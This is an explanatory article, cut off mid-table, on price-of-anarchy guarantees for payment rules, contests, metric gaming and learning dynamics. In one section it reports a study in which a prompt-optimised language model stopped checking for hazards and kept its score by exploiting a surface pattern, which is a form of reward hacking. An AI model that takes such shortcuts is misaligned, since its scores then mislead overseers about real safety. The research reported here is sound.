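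The third term is the pay that clients would give up by leaving this task for their part in the optimum. The last term is the pay that others would get by joining it. At equilibrium, no client gains by switching alone, so across all tasks the pay given up is at least the pay gained. Adding up the inequalities therefore shows that optimal welfare is at most ρ times equilibrium welfare. Because the inequalities are linear in F and ρ, a computer can efficiently find the pay rule with the smallest ρ. Chandan and colleagues prove that this value is exact for the class of games.

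In a covering task, only the first client adds value. For a covering task worth 1, the inequalities lead to a rule that pays a lone client 1, each of two clients 0.42, each of three 0.25 and each of four 0.18. If F(k) is the payment to each of k clients, then F(k + 1) = k·F(k) − 1/(e − 1). With many clients the ratio is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so every equilibrium keeps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the possible welfare. Chandan and colleagues compare their argument to Gairing's 2009 argument for covering problems.

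The same inequalities give the worst cases for the other two rules. The table also includes the price of stability.

| Rule for covering tasks | Result in the ten-client example | Worst price of anarchy, many clients | Worst price of stability, many clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best worst case | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

In the ten-client example, the best worst-case rule leaves six clients on the shared task, for welfare of 1.4. This rule has a better guarantee than marginal pay, but its best equilibrium can be worse. Suppose each client's private task is worth slightly less than the shared task pays when everyone does it. The shared task then pays more however many others choose it, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose it. With many clients, the ratio of optimal welfare to equilibrium welfare approaches 1.58.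 Under marginal pay, the optimum is always an equilibrium. Marginal pay is therefore better for a server that can suggest who does what, while the other rule gives a better guarantee if the server has to accept whichever equilibrium clients reach.

Chandan and colleagues also compared optimal rules with marginal pay on 100,000 randomly generated welfare functions with diminishing returns. Optimal rules lowered the worst-case ratio by a factor of about 1.14 on average. The difference can be larger on roads. With 100 drivers and delays that rise linearly with traffic, charging each driver for the delay they cause others raises the worst-case price of anarchy from 2.5 to 3. The best charges based only on information about each road lower it to about 2.01.

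All these rules require the server to recognise duplicated work. Suppose two clients do the same task worth 1, and one disguises its copy as a different task of equal value. The disguise raises its pay by 0.5 under an equal split, 0.58 under the best worst-case rule and 1 under marginal pay. The rules that most strongly discourage crowding therefore give clients the most reason to hide it. As with the monotone rewards for creators, an equal split doesn't reduce total pay when more clients do the same task.

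### How AI agents respond to shared rewards

These calculations assume that clients care only about their own pay. Malenfant (2026) tested this assumption on language models in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. A model could answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a fee to learn which option was unsafe for a partner. The partner followed a script, so paying the fee always led to team success, worth 1 in total. The model received a share of this reward, so it earned more by helping only if its share was greater than 0.35 plus the fee. Clients face the same free-riding problem when they share a model's value.

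Malenfant varied the share and the fee over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra began to help in most cases at a share that was, on average, within 0.03 of the prediction. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 helped in most cases throughout. Fable 5 paid the fee in 98 per cent of the decisions where paying lowered its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly.

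Even Opus did not act only on its own payoff. It helped in 15 per cent of decisions just below the predicted share, but in 46 per cent of all decisions where helping did not raise its payoff. A designer who assumed purely selfish agents would therefore underestimate how much some models help.

In another experiment, Malenfant used a program that rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the rate at which it paid to check for hazards fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. In the training games, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the model could learn to avoid it without checking. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and reversing the pattern reduced it to zero. With the optimised prompt, the model used an easier way to reach the same score, as the client does in the two-effort example.

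Malenfant's remedy was to change the training score. The new method compares games that look identical but hide different hazards and credits a check only for what it adds to the result. Models trained this way kept checking when the pattern changed. Muse Spark and Opus also used the information reliably, but smaller open models often failed to act on it.

Agents can also change their own incentives. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), each agent decides how to divide its loss, the quantity it tries to minimise, among all the agents. An agent might keep 90 per cent of its own loss and pass 10 per cent to another, which then has a reason to reduce it. The total loss stays the same. If every agent divides its loss equally, they all minimise the same average.

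Agents normally can't compute the price of anarchy for the whole game, so Gemp and colleagues derive an upper limit on a local version that covers only the agents' next small step. An agent keeps its current division while its loss is falling and otherwise tries a different division. The method improved results for individuals and groups in several tests, including a prisoner's dilemma and a road network where an extra road slows everyone down.

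The local measure can fail to detect a bad equilibrium, because it falls to 1 wherever the agents have no reason to take another step. A small constant in the update rule can keep them experimenting. Sharing incentives also doesn't fix a bad metric. If two clients in the two-effort example shared all their pay and costs, each would still put k times as much effort into gaming as into real work, because gaming would still raise their joint pay.

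In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let agents pay each other directly. Each user first decides what their agent will pay the others after each outcome, and the agents then learn by repeated play. In one prisoner's dilemma without payments, both agents learn to defect and earn 1/3 each. If the first agent offers slightly more than 1/3 for cooperation, the second cooperates. The first then earns almost 5/3 after the payment, and the agents' total rises from 2/3 to 2. But an equilibrium in which the second agent pays the first yields a total of only 1, so payments don't guarantee the best outcome.

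Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in a wide range of games, at least one player gains by offering payments to other players if nobody else does. In two-player games, equilibrium payments never leave either player worse off. But people outside the game may lose. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders can use payments to collude, which reduces the seller's revenue almost to zero. Similarly, clients who split a fixed pot in proportion to their scores could pay each other to do less. They would save effort, and the server would pay the same pot for less work.

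## Paying by rank

A server can also pay clients by comparing their scores with each other. This is convenient when it has a fixed budget, or can tell which score is better without knowing what a point is worth. Three rules are common:

- **Winner-take-all:** the participant with the highest score gets the whole prize.
- **Graded prizes:** each rank has a fixed prize, and neighbouring ranks may share a grade.
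- **Proportional sharing:** each participant gets a share of a fixed pot equal to their score divided by the sum of all scores. The margin matters here as well as the order.

### One pot and two clients

Suppose two identical clients in the two-effort example compete for one prize V, which goes to the one with the higher score. Each bears its own effort cost whether it wins or loses. The minimum effort cost of reaching a score of m is still m²/(2(1 + k²)).

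In equilibrium, both clients randomise their scores because neither can settle on a fixed one. If both aimed for the same score, either could win outright by scoring slightly more. If one aimed higher, it could save effort by dropping to just above the other.

Let F(m) be the probability that the rival scores below m. A client that aims for m expects V·F(m) − m²/(2(1 + k²)). It will randomise only among scores that give it the same expected payoff. The lowest of these scores is zero, which costs nothing and never wins, so the payoff must be zero throughout. This gives

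F(m) = m²/(2(1 + k²)V),

up to the score at which F reaches 1. On average, each client spends V/2 on effort and does (2/3)·√(2V/(1 + k²)) of real work. Welfare per client is the second amount minus the first. It is highest at V = 8/(9(1 + k²)), where it equals 4/(9(1 + k²)). The optimum is 1/2, so the ratio is 9(1 + k²)/8.

Under proportional sharing, the clients have no reason to randomise. When both score m, an extra point adds P/(4m) to a client's pay from a pot P and costs the client m/(1 + k²), so they settle where the two are equal, at m² = P(1 + k²)/4. The table compares the rules at k = 0.5. All figures except total pay are averages per client.

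| Reward rule | Total pay | Score | Real work | Gaming | Welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rate, 0.8 per point | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 1.25 |
| One prize | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.356 | 1.41 |
| Same pot, shared in proportion | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.288 | 1.73 |
| Larger pot, shared in proportion | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 1.25 |

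As before, the reward rule doesn't change the mix of real work and gaming. The single prize adds a factor of 9/8, nearly all of it from randomised effort. If both clients always scored their average of 0.89, welfare would be 0.395, almost as high as under linear pay. Randomising lowers welfare because cost rises with the square of the score, so a varying score has a higher average cost than a steady one with the same mean.

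Proportional sharing can match linear pay, but only if the server offers a pot of 3.2 for 1.6 of real work. The server would need to recover the difference, for instance through joining fees. With one prize, the server pays 0.71 for 1.42 of real work and keeps the whole surplus, so the clients' expected gain is zero.

The single prize also has to be about the right size. At four times the best size, or 2.84 here, the burden of the clients' effort equals the value of their real work, so welfare is zero. Larger prizes make welfare negative.

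### When only the best entry counts

A single prize can instead produce more welfare than linear pay if the server uses only the better of the two updates. Welfare is then the real work in that update minus both clients' costs. Total welfare is 0.20 when the server pays both clients by the point at the best rate, 0.4, and 0.256 when it offers one prize of 0.256. Randomising helps here because one client often puts in much more effort than the other, so less of the total goes into the update that the server throws away.

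Paying only one client, at 0.8 per point, does better still, with welfare of 0.40. The case for a contest is therefore stronger when the server doesn't know in advance who will produce the best entry. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) studies contestants who have private costs and decide whether to take part. It proves that the expected quality of the best entry under winner-take-all is at least a third of what it would be in the best possible contest. That factor of 3 compares one contest with another, so it isn't a price of anarchy.

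### Luck and the choice of prizes

The loss from randomised effort disappears if luck plays a large enough part in the result. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled two workers whose output is the sum of effort and luck. The winner gets W₁ and the loser W₂. Each worker adds effort until its marginal cost equals

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0),

where g(0) is the rate at which a little extra output raises the chance of winning when the two are level. Effort therefore depends on the gap between the prizes, and the level of the prizes affects only whether workers enter. An employer can set the gap so that this expression equals the value of a unit of output. Workers who are indifferent to risk then work exactly as hard as they would under the efficient piece rate. Lazear and Rosen suggest that firms rank executives and pay salespeople by output because a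 salesperson's output is easy to measure.

In the two-effort example, suppose each score includes bell-shaped luck with a standard deviation of 0.5. A prize gap of 1.42 then gives each client the same incentive as the best linear rate, and both score 1 before luck. The ratio is 1.25 again, because luck has removed the factor of 9/8 but has not reduced gaming. With a standard deviation of only 0.2, the corresponding gap would be 0.57. A client who did nothing would then save 0.40 in effort and lose only 0.28 in expected prizes, so steady effort would no longer be an equilibrium.

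More prizes can help too. With three identical clients, no luck and a single prize, the ratio at k = 0.5 is 1.67 if all three behave alike. Splitting the money equally between the top two lowers it to 1.35, if the server chooses the best total in each case. *Optimal grading contests* (Goel, 2022) reviews earlier research that agrees with this. It found that rewarding everyone but the last equally produces the most effort when contestants know each other's abilities, while a single prize generally does so when abilities are private.

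Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that a single prize maximises total effort when extreme luck is rare, but that sharing the prize is better when extreme luck is common, as in sales of creative products. Goel shows that no one way of dividing the prizes is best for every group of contestants, because a larger middle prize encourages weaker contestants to try for it but makes stronger ones more willing to settle for it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Optimal Grading*, take the prizes as fixed and derive which neighbouring ranks should share a grade when a lottery assigns the prizes within each grade.

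Much of this research looks for the rule that produces the most effort, which isn't the same as the most welfare, especially when part of that effort goes into gaming. Unequal prizes can also make results more erratic. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, proves that for a broad class of costs they raise average output but make it riskier. (The three-client example falls outside that class, since the single prize there yields less real work for the same money.)

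### Guarantees for contests and shared pots

The best-known guarantee for proportional sharing is a price of anarchy of at most 4/3, which Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004. In their model, users bid money for a divisible resource, such as capacity on a network link, and each gets a share equal to their bid divided by the sum of all bids. The guarantee holds only if every user has diminishing returns.

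A simple case shows where the 4/3 comes from. One large user values the resource at 1 per unit, and many tiny users value it at 1/2. At equilibrium, each user's value per unit, multiplied by the share that others hold, equals the total of all bids. Each tiny user holds almost nothing, so the total is 1/2, and the large user must hold half the resource. Welfare is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, but it would be 1 if the large user held everything. The large user doesn't bid more because a higher bid would also raise the price of the share it already has.

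This result doesn't carry over to clients who compete through effort. Bids are transfers, so they don't count as a loss. If users had to spend the same 1/2 on gaming instead, welfare would be 1/4, and the ratio would be 4.

Budgets weaken the guarantee even when bids are money. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (2014) caps each bidder's contribution to welfare at what that bidder can afford, and proves that the price of anarchy is then at most about 2.78. It also constructs cases in which the price of anarchy is almost 2.

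Contests in general have no such limit. *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes* (2022) gives an example with two players and two contests. Each contest splits a prize of slightly more than 2 among all who complete its task, and each task costs a player 1. With prizes of 2.1, both players do both tasks, and each is left with 0.1. If each did a different task, the contests would pay out the same prizes for half the effort, and the total surplus would be 2.2 instead of 0.2. The ratio is 11, and it grows without limit as the prizes approach 2. Vetta's limit of 2 doesn't apply because duplicated work lowers welfare here. There is still no limit if welfare leaves out costs, because a player may skip a valuable contest to avoid a cost that welfare doesn't count.

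### When a cleaner metric leads to more gaming

In all these contests the prizes were fixed in advance. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that partly cleaning a metric to make it harder to game can increase gaming if scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, but never does if scores assign a fixed number of places by rank.

Cleaning a metric makes gaming move the score less, but it also makes buyers trust the score more, so each point is worth more. Gaming increases when trust rises faster than the score's exposure to gaming falls. Gans and Kominers find that this happens exactly when gameable variation dominates the metric.

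A small model, made up here for illustration, shows both effects. People differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and in a natural knack for the test that is unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of 4. A person's score is quality plus k times the sum of their knack and their gaming effort g. Gaming effort costs g²/2. In the price market, buyers pay the expected quality of someone with that score, so an extra point is worth 1/(1 + 16k²) and gaming is k/(1 + 16k²). In the rank market, a fixed set of places goes to people in order of score, and the values of the places follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An extra point is then worth 1/√(1 + 16k²), and gaming is k/√(1 + 16k²).

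| k | Share of score variation due to knack | Value of a point, prices | Gaming, prices | Gaming, fixed places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

As k falls from 1 to 0.25, gaming doubles in the price market. It starts to fall only once quality accounts for more than half of the variation. With fixed places, gaming falls whenever k falls. Cleaning the metric bunches the scores together, so each extra point moves a person up more places, but this never fully makes up for the smaller effect of gaming on the score.

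Fixed places can lead to more gaming. The right-hand column has more of it, clearly so in the first three rows. This is because buyers can respond to a bad metric by paying everyone nearly the same, but the best places stay just as valuable however bad the metric is.

More gaming doesn't always mean less welfare. In the two-effort example, cutting k from 2 to 1 raises the best linear rate from 0.2 to 0.5 and gaming from 0.4 to 0.5. Welfare also rises, from 0.10 to 0.25, because clients do more real work.

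Gans and Kominers also ask whether gaming puts the wrong people in the best places. The answer depends on their prize-curvature index, which determines when gaming improves the sorting of people into places and when a perfect metric would make it worse. This is probably because the gaps between prizes affect who games most. If the gaps widen towards the top, strong candidates have the most to gain from extra points, and their gaming may increase their lead over weaker ones. If the largest gaps are near the bottom, weaker candidates game more and may catch up.

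### Public leaderboards for language models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by asking users to vote between answers from two anonymous models. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. A high rank attracts customers and investors, so developers are in a contest even though Arena pays no prize.

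Developers can improve their rank without improving a model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference version, Meta published one of them, which took second place. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also competes on Arena.

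To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain the difference, and a developer who publishes the better score benefits from that chance. This is gaming in the strict sense, because the metric rises without any change in the model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. These results are safer to rely on than the paper's simulation, because the paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

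Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that developers can gain from submitting copies of a model even when everything is public. Each copy gives the developer another chance of coming first. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them submits 11 copies instead, its chance rises to 55 per cent. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, a single copy moved some models up seven places or more.

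Their remedy asks developers to rank their own models in advance. No model can then score higher than one its developer placed above it. A developer with two copies of a model has to rank one above the other before the votes come in, so the second copy no longer gives it a second chance at a high score. But developers may have reason to misreport their ranking. A developer with a good chance of topping the list of open models might rank its open model above a slightly better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open model's score.

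Developers can also train for the test. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place, which is a rough measure of how hard gaming is. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models developers who divide effort between real quality and benchmark-specific tuning, as in the two-effort example, and who can also influence which skills the benchmark rewards.

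The incentive to game for rank may be growing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the gap between first and tenth place on Arena shrank by 53 per cent between July 2024 and September 2026. When scores are closer together, gaining the same few points moves a model up more places. Yet the developers did not all converge on the same strengths, and usage on OpenRouter, which gives access to many models, spread across more of them. Raman and colleagues caution that their data doesn't show that leaderboards caused any of this.

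A price of anarchy for Arena would need several quantities that these studies did not measure.

| Quantity | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Points or places gained by gaming | 17 points between identical copies (Singh and colleagues); seven or more places for some models in simulations (Hays and colleagues) |
| How much of a higher score is real improvement | One training experiment (Singh and colleagues) |
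| Value of a higher place to a developer | None directly; models within 150 points of the leader had 70 per cent of observed usage (Raman and colleagues) |
| Cost of real work and of gaming | No costs in money or effort; only the number of datasets to train on (*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*) |
| Users' welfare, now and at the optimum | None |

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyze a model in which developers can inflate their scores. They find that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, so a ratio for such a game would have to use a looser notion of equilibrium.

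A weaker link between rank and quality also cannot replace the missing welfare figures. *CHASE* (2026) simulates documents that adapt to a ranking system over 20 rounds, with separate judgments of their quality. The correlation between quality and the features that help a document rank well fell in all six subject areas, by between 0.018 and 0.107. But average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in retail.

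## When a correct ratio misleads

An operator who concludes that its system loses little because the price of anarchy is provably at most 1.1 is assuming that zero is a sensible point from which to measure welfare, that participants settle into the kind of play the proof covers, and that total welfare is what matters. An operator who reads a high ratio as a sign of heavy losses is assuming that participants could really end up in the worst equilibrium. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even when the ratio is correct.

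### The choice of zero

In the two-effort example, with a pay rate of 1 and k = 0.5, gaming lowers welfare from 0.5 to 0.375, a ratio of 1.33. Suppose the shared model was already worth 9.5 before the client joined, and the operator counts that value as welfare. The optimum becomes 10 and equilibrium welfare 9.875, so the ratio falls to 1.013. The client still faces the same incentives and games just as much, so the loss is still 0.125. That is 25 per cent of what the client could add, but only 1.25 per cent of the total. An operator deciding whether to audit this client needs the 25 per cent figure, because an audit can't affect the 9.5 the model was already worth.

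Published guarantees have the same weakness. In the top-K model of recommendation, with 100 items and a noise level of 1, the price of anarchy is at most 1.14, but users get about 4.6 of a possible 5.6 units even when every item is irrelevant. If every user could get a perfect list, the limit of 1.14 would guarantee users about 4.9 units. That is about 0.3 more than they get from irrelevant items, or about a third of the 1 unit that creators can add. If the ratio counted only what creators add, it could therefore be slightly above 3.

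Removing a constant has the opposite effect. The limit of 5/2 for large players on road networks holds only if the constant part of each road's delay is zero or more. Piliouras and colleagues point out that real delays can have a negative constant without ever being negative themselves. If a machine takes one second per job and needs a one-second pause between jobs, x jobs take 2x − 1 seconds, so the constant is −1. Curves that analysts fit to delay data often have negative coefficients too.

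They prove that if delays only have to be positive and rise with traffic, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. In one example, two agents choose between two identical machines. An agent alone on a machine has a delay of 0.0001, and two agents on the same machine have a delay of 0.01 each. If both choose by tossing a coin, neither can do better by favouring one machine, so this is an equilibrium. The average delay is 0.00505, which is 50.5 times the optimum. If the delays were 1 and 2 instead, coin-tossing would give a ratio of 1.5.

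Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, propose measuring gains from a chosen reference point instead of from zero. They motivate this with a road that every driver must take before reaching a choice of routes. In Pigou's example, selfish drivers average 60 minutes when they could average 45. Adding a three-hour motorway before the two roads lowers the ratio from 1.33 to 240/225, or 1.07, although nobody drives any differently after the fork.

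Their reference point is each traveller's reservation cost, the cost at which that traveller would stay at home. A traveller's gain is the reservation cost minus the actual cost, and the Invariant Price of Anarchy is the best possible welfare from these gains divided by welfare at the worst equilibrium. If an analyst adds the motorway's cost to both the journey cost and the reservation cost, it cancels out of the gain. The table applies this to Pigou's roads, adding up the gains across drivers.

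| Longest journey drivers would accept | Average gain at the optimum | Average gain at equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 minutes | 20 | 5 | 4.00 |
| 90 minutes | 45 | 30 | 1.50 |
| 180 minutes | 135 | 120 | 1.13 |

The ratio no longer depends on how the analyst writes down the costs, but it depends heavily on each participant's reservation cost, which is hard to observe. The analyst has to identify what each participant would do otherwise, value that alternative in the same terms as the costs, and check that every participant does better than their alternative in every outcome being compared. In a case study of Zurich, Shilov and colleagues meet the last condition by assuming that travellers have no convenient alternative, which makes the reservation costs large. Large reservation costs also push the ratio towards 1, much as the extra 9.5 did.

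In the two-effort example, the obvious reference point is a client that stays out and produces nothing, which leaves the ratio at 1.33. If the server could replace this client with one that produces welfare of 0.3, the relevant gains would be 0.2 and 0.075, and their ratio 2.67.

### Equilibria that players would leave

Participants may never reach the worst equilibrium. In the example that proved the 5/2 limit cannot be lowered, the worst equilibrium has three players running their jobs on each other's machines. Each job takes 5 minutes, but would take 2 if all three players used their own machines.

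Piliouras and colleagues consider players who are slightly less predictable. If each of the other two players stays at home with probability q, going elsewhere takes 5 + q minutes on average, and staying at home takes 5 − 3q.

| Chance that each other player stays at home | Going elsewhere | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 2.0 |

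Staying at home is better unless both of the others are certain to go elsewhere. A player with any doubt about that goes home, which gives the others more reason to go home too. Piliouras and colleagues prove that players who start with some chance of making each choice, and steadily shift towards whichever is better for them, never end up in the 5-minute equilibrium. In a second standard example, with four players, the players can linger near the bad equilibrium before moving to the optimum.

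This happens because, to make a limit exact, a theorist has to tune the game until every player is indifferent between the bad choice and the good one, which leaves players no reason to stay at the equilibrium. The two-task example, in which pay by marginal contribution loses half the possible welfare, has the same weakness. Client 1 does task A only because client 2 is certain to be idle. If client 2 occasionally tried A, client 1 would earn more from B, and both would move to the optimum.

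If the worst equilibrium is unstable, the limit is pessimistic but still correct. A system with a limit of 2.5 can't exceed that ratio at equilibrium. But the limit can mislead a designer who compares rules by their worst cases. For covering tasks, choosing the rule with the best worst case instead of rewarding marginal contribution can make the best equilibrium worse, with no benefit if clients would never have stayed in the equilibrium that the rule protects against.

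### Average cases and refinements

One response is to average over equilibria. The 2014 paper *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* defines an average price of anarchy that weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead players to it.

Piliouras and colleagues analyse a game with two players and two equilibria. Each player bears a cost of 1 in the good equilibrium, 2 in the bad one and 3 if they fail to coordinate, so the ordinary price of anarchy is 2. If players start from a random point and gradually shift towards lower-cost choices, about 74 per cent of starting points lead to the good equilibrium, so the average price is 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 2, or 1.26. If the bad equilibrium costs w instead of 2, the ordinary price is w, which can grow without limit, but the average price stays below 2.

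The average price still depends on where zero is set on the cost scale. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost leaves the players' incentives and the 74 per cent unchanged, but the good equilibrium now costs 0.01 and the bad one 1.01, so the average price rises to about 27. An analyst can make it as large as they like by choosing which constant to subtract.

Traffic research has also examined how bad the ratio gets at realistic volumes. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that under fairly general conditions the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. It also reports an estimate for Singapore of between 1.11 and 1.22 for an upper bound on the price of anarchy, which is still below the worst case of 4/3 for simple delays.

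Another response is to exclude implausible equilibria. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium survives when every player has a tiny chance of making each possible choice by mistake. Requiring this excludes the bad outcome in the two-task example, even in the version where B is worth 0.9 and client 1 strictly prefers A while client 2 is idle. Client 2 never earns less from A than from idling, and earns more whenever client 1 does B by mistake. So client 2 does A, and client 1 is then better off doing B.

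Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, show that perfect equilibria can be better than the worst Nash equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor. But in congestion games whose delays are polynomials of degree d, the price of anarchy for perfect equilibria can still be as high as d raised to a power proportional to d.

Learners may also fail to find perfect equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues give a game with two players and two choices each in which gradient descent, a standard method that improves a strategy in small steps, often stops at a much worse equilibrium. The same can happen in the two-task example with B worth 0.9. If client 1 seldom tries B at first and client 2 seldom tries A, client 1 may give up on B before client 2 discovers that A is worth choosing. In the game from Anagnostides and colleagues, requiring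 each player to keep a 1 per cent chance of making each choice led gradient descent to the best outcome. An operator might similarly ask clients to try other tasks now and then, but one small example is weak evidence that this would help.

### Low regret and wasted effort

Guarantees based on smoothness also cover participants who keep learning, provided their regret becomes small. Low regret is a weaker condition than it sounds. Piliouras and colleagues give an example in which two agents choose between two machines, and each machine takes one minute per user. Each agent can also add a useless step, which here takes a quarter of a minute.

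The agents swap machines every round, so they never share one, but both add the useless step every time. Each job takes 1.25 minutes. Regret compares this with the best single fixed action, which is to stay on one machine and skip the step. The other agent would be on that machine half the time, so the fixed action would take 1.5 minutes on average. Neither agent has any regret, although each could save 0.25 minutes every round by dropping the step.

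Ordinary learning algorithms probably wouldn't behave like this. In the proof, the agents follow a script and switch to a standard algorithm only if their costs differ from what the script predicts. The welfare guarantee also still holds, since 1.25 is well below 2.5. But an operator can't treat low regret as evidence that clients have stopped wasting effort.

The guarantee may also be too loose to exclude anything. If ten agents all pick the same one of these two machines, each waits 10 minutes instead of the 5 an even split would take. That ratio of 2 is the worst possible here, and a limit of 2.5 allows it. Yet any agent could have kept its expected wait to 5.5 minutes, whatever the others did, by tossing a coin to choose its machine.

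### Learners who overshoot

In the cases so far, an unreliable ratio has mostly overstated the loss, but it can badly understate the loss if participants never settle into an equilibrium. Suppose many drivers choose between two identical roads. An even split is the only equilibrium and also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. But if one road is busier today and too many of its drivers switch, the other road will be busier tomorrow.

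Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed this for drivers who use multiplicative weights, a common learning algorithm. After each round, a driver multiplies the chance of taking each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, then rescales the two chances to add up to 1. The learning rate ε determines how strongly the driver reacts. If a share x of the N drivers is on the first road and the delay is the number of drivers raised to the power p, the next share is

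x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x^p − (1 − x)^p))), where a is approximately εN^p.

Suppose p = 1 and 60 per cent of drivers start on the first road. At a = 3, that share goes to 45 per cent, then 52, then 49, and settles at 50. At a = 10, it goes to 17 per cent, then 99, then 1, and eventually alternates between about 0.7 and 99.3 per cent. On any given day, nearly all drivers are then on one road, and the average delay is 1.97 times the optimum.

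Chotibut and colleagues proved that this ratio approaches 2 when p = 1, and Piliouras and colleagues extended the result to higher powers. Near the even split, each round multiplies a small imbalance by 1 − ap/2^p. The imbalance dies out only if this factor is above −1, so a must be below 2^(p+1)/p. Above that threshold, almost every starting point leads to the two-day cycle. As a grows, the average cost approaches 2^p times the optimum, because a road with all N drivers has 2^p times the delay of a road with half that number.

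The third column below gives the worst ratio at equilibrium on any network with delays of degree p, when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. This ratio grows only in proportion to p/ln p.

| Degree p | Learning is stable if a is below | Worst ratio at equilibrium | Ratio for very fast learners on two identical roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.15 | 16 |
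| 10 | 205 | 3.51 | 1,024 |

Larger populations must learn more slowly to remain stable. With p = 1, learning is stable for ε up to about 0.04 with 100 drivers, but only up to about 0.0004 with 10,000. The equilibrium ratio, however, improves with size. Chotibut and colleagues calculate that if N drivers choose between the roads by tossing coins, the ratio is 1 + 1/N, which is 1.5 for two drivers and 1.01 for a hundred. An analyst who looked only at equilibria would therefore expect a larger system to do better, even though its learning is less stable at the same ε.

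Drivers could avoid the problem by dividing every delay by the largest possible one, which gives a ≈ ε. Piliouras and colleagues object that drivers would need to know the total traffic and the delay formula to do this, and would then barely react to ordinary delays. At p = 10, for example, the delay when traffic is evenly split is only about a thousandth of the maximum. Letting ε shrink over time helps eventually, but they calculate that the number of rounds needed for a meaningful guarantee grows at least as fast as m^(2p) for m roads. For ten roads and p = 4, that is a factor of 100 million.

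The cycle doesn't show up in averages, because over time each of the two roads carries half the traffic, exactly as at equilibrium. Creators who all watch the same earnings dashboard could overshoot in the same way. They might crowd into an underserved topic one month and abandon it the next, while the yearly totals for each topic would look balanced.

None of this contradicts the theorem about learners, because these drivers have high regret. A driver who stuck to one road would find it almost empty every other day and would spend half as long in traffic. The theorem adds the players' regrets to its limit on average cost, and here those regrets are large.

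### What worst-case limits are good for

An operator can use a worst-case bound without predicting how participants will behave. The average ratio of 1.26 assumes random starting points and a particular way of learning, and an operator rarely knows where participants start or how they learn. If everybody started near the bad equilibrium, the ratio would be 2. A bound proved by smoothness covers every Nash equilibrium and every coarse correlated equilibrium, so it holds for whichever of these the participants reach, wherever they start.

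The limit also holds for learners who adjust slowly enough for their regret to become small. Operators can influence this, for instance by changing rewards gradually or by not sending everyone the same signal at once. They can also estimate regret from their records if they can work out what participants would have earned from other actions. If regret is low, the zero point is sensible and the limit is close to 1, operators can safely infer a small total loss from a low ratio. A high limit supports much weaker conclusions, because it may describe an outcome that nobody would stay in.

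### Who bears the loss

A small total loss can still be a large loss for somebody. In the earlier example with 90 sports fans and 10 travel enthusiasts, the price of anarchy was only 1.11, but the travel enthusiasts got nothing.

Suppose several hospitals train a model to diagnose 950 patients with common illnesses and 50 with rare ones, and only two outcomes are possible.

| | Common illnesses | Rare illnesses | Correct diagnoses |
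|---|---|---|---|
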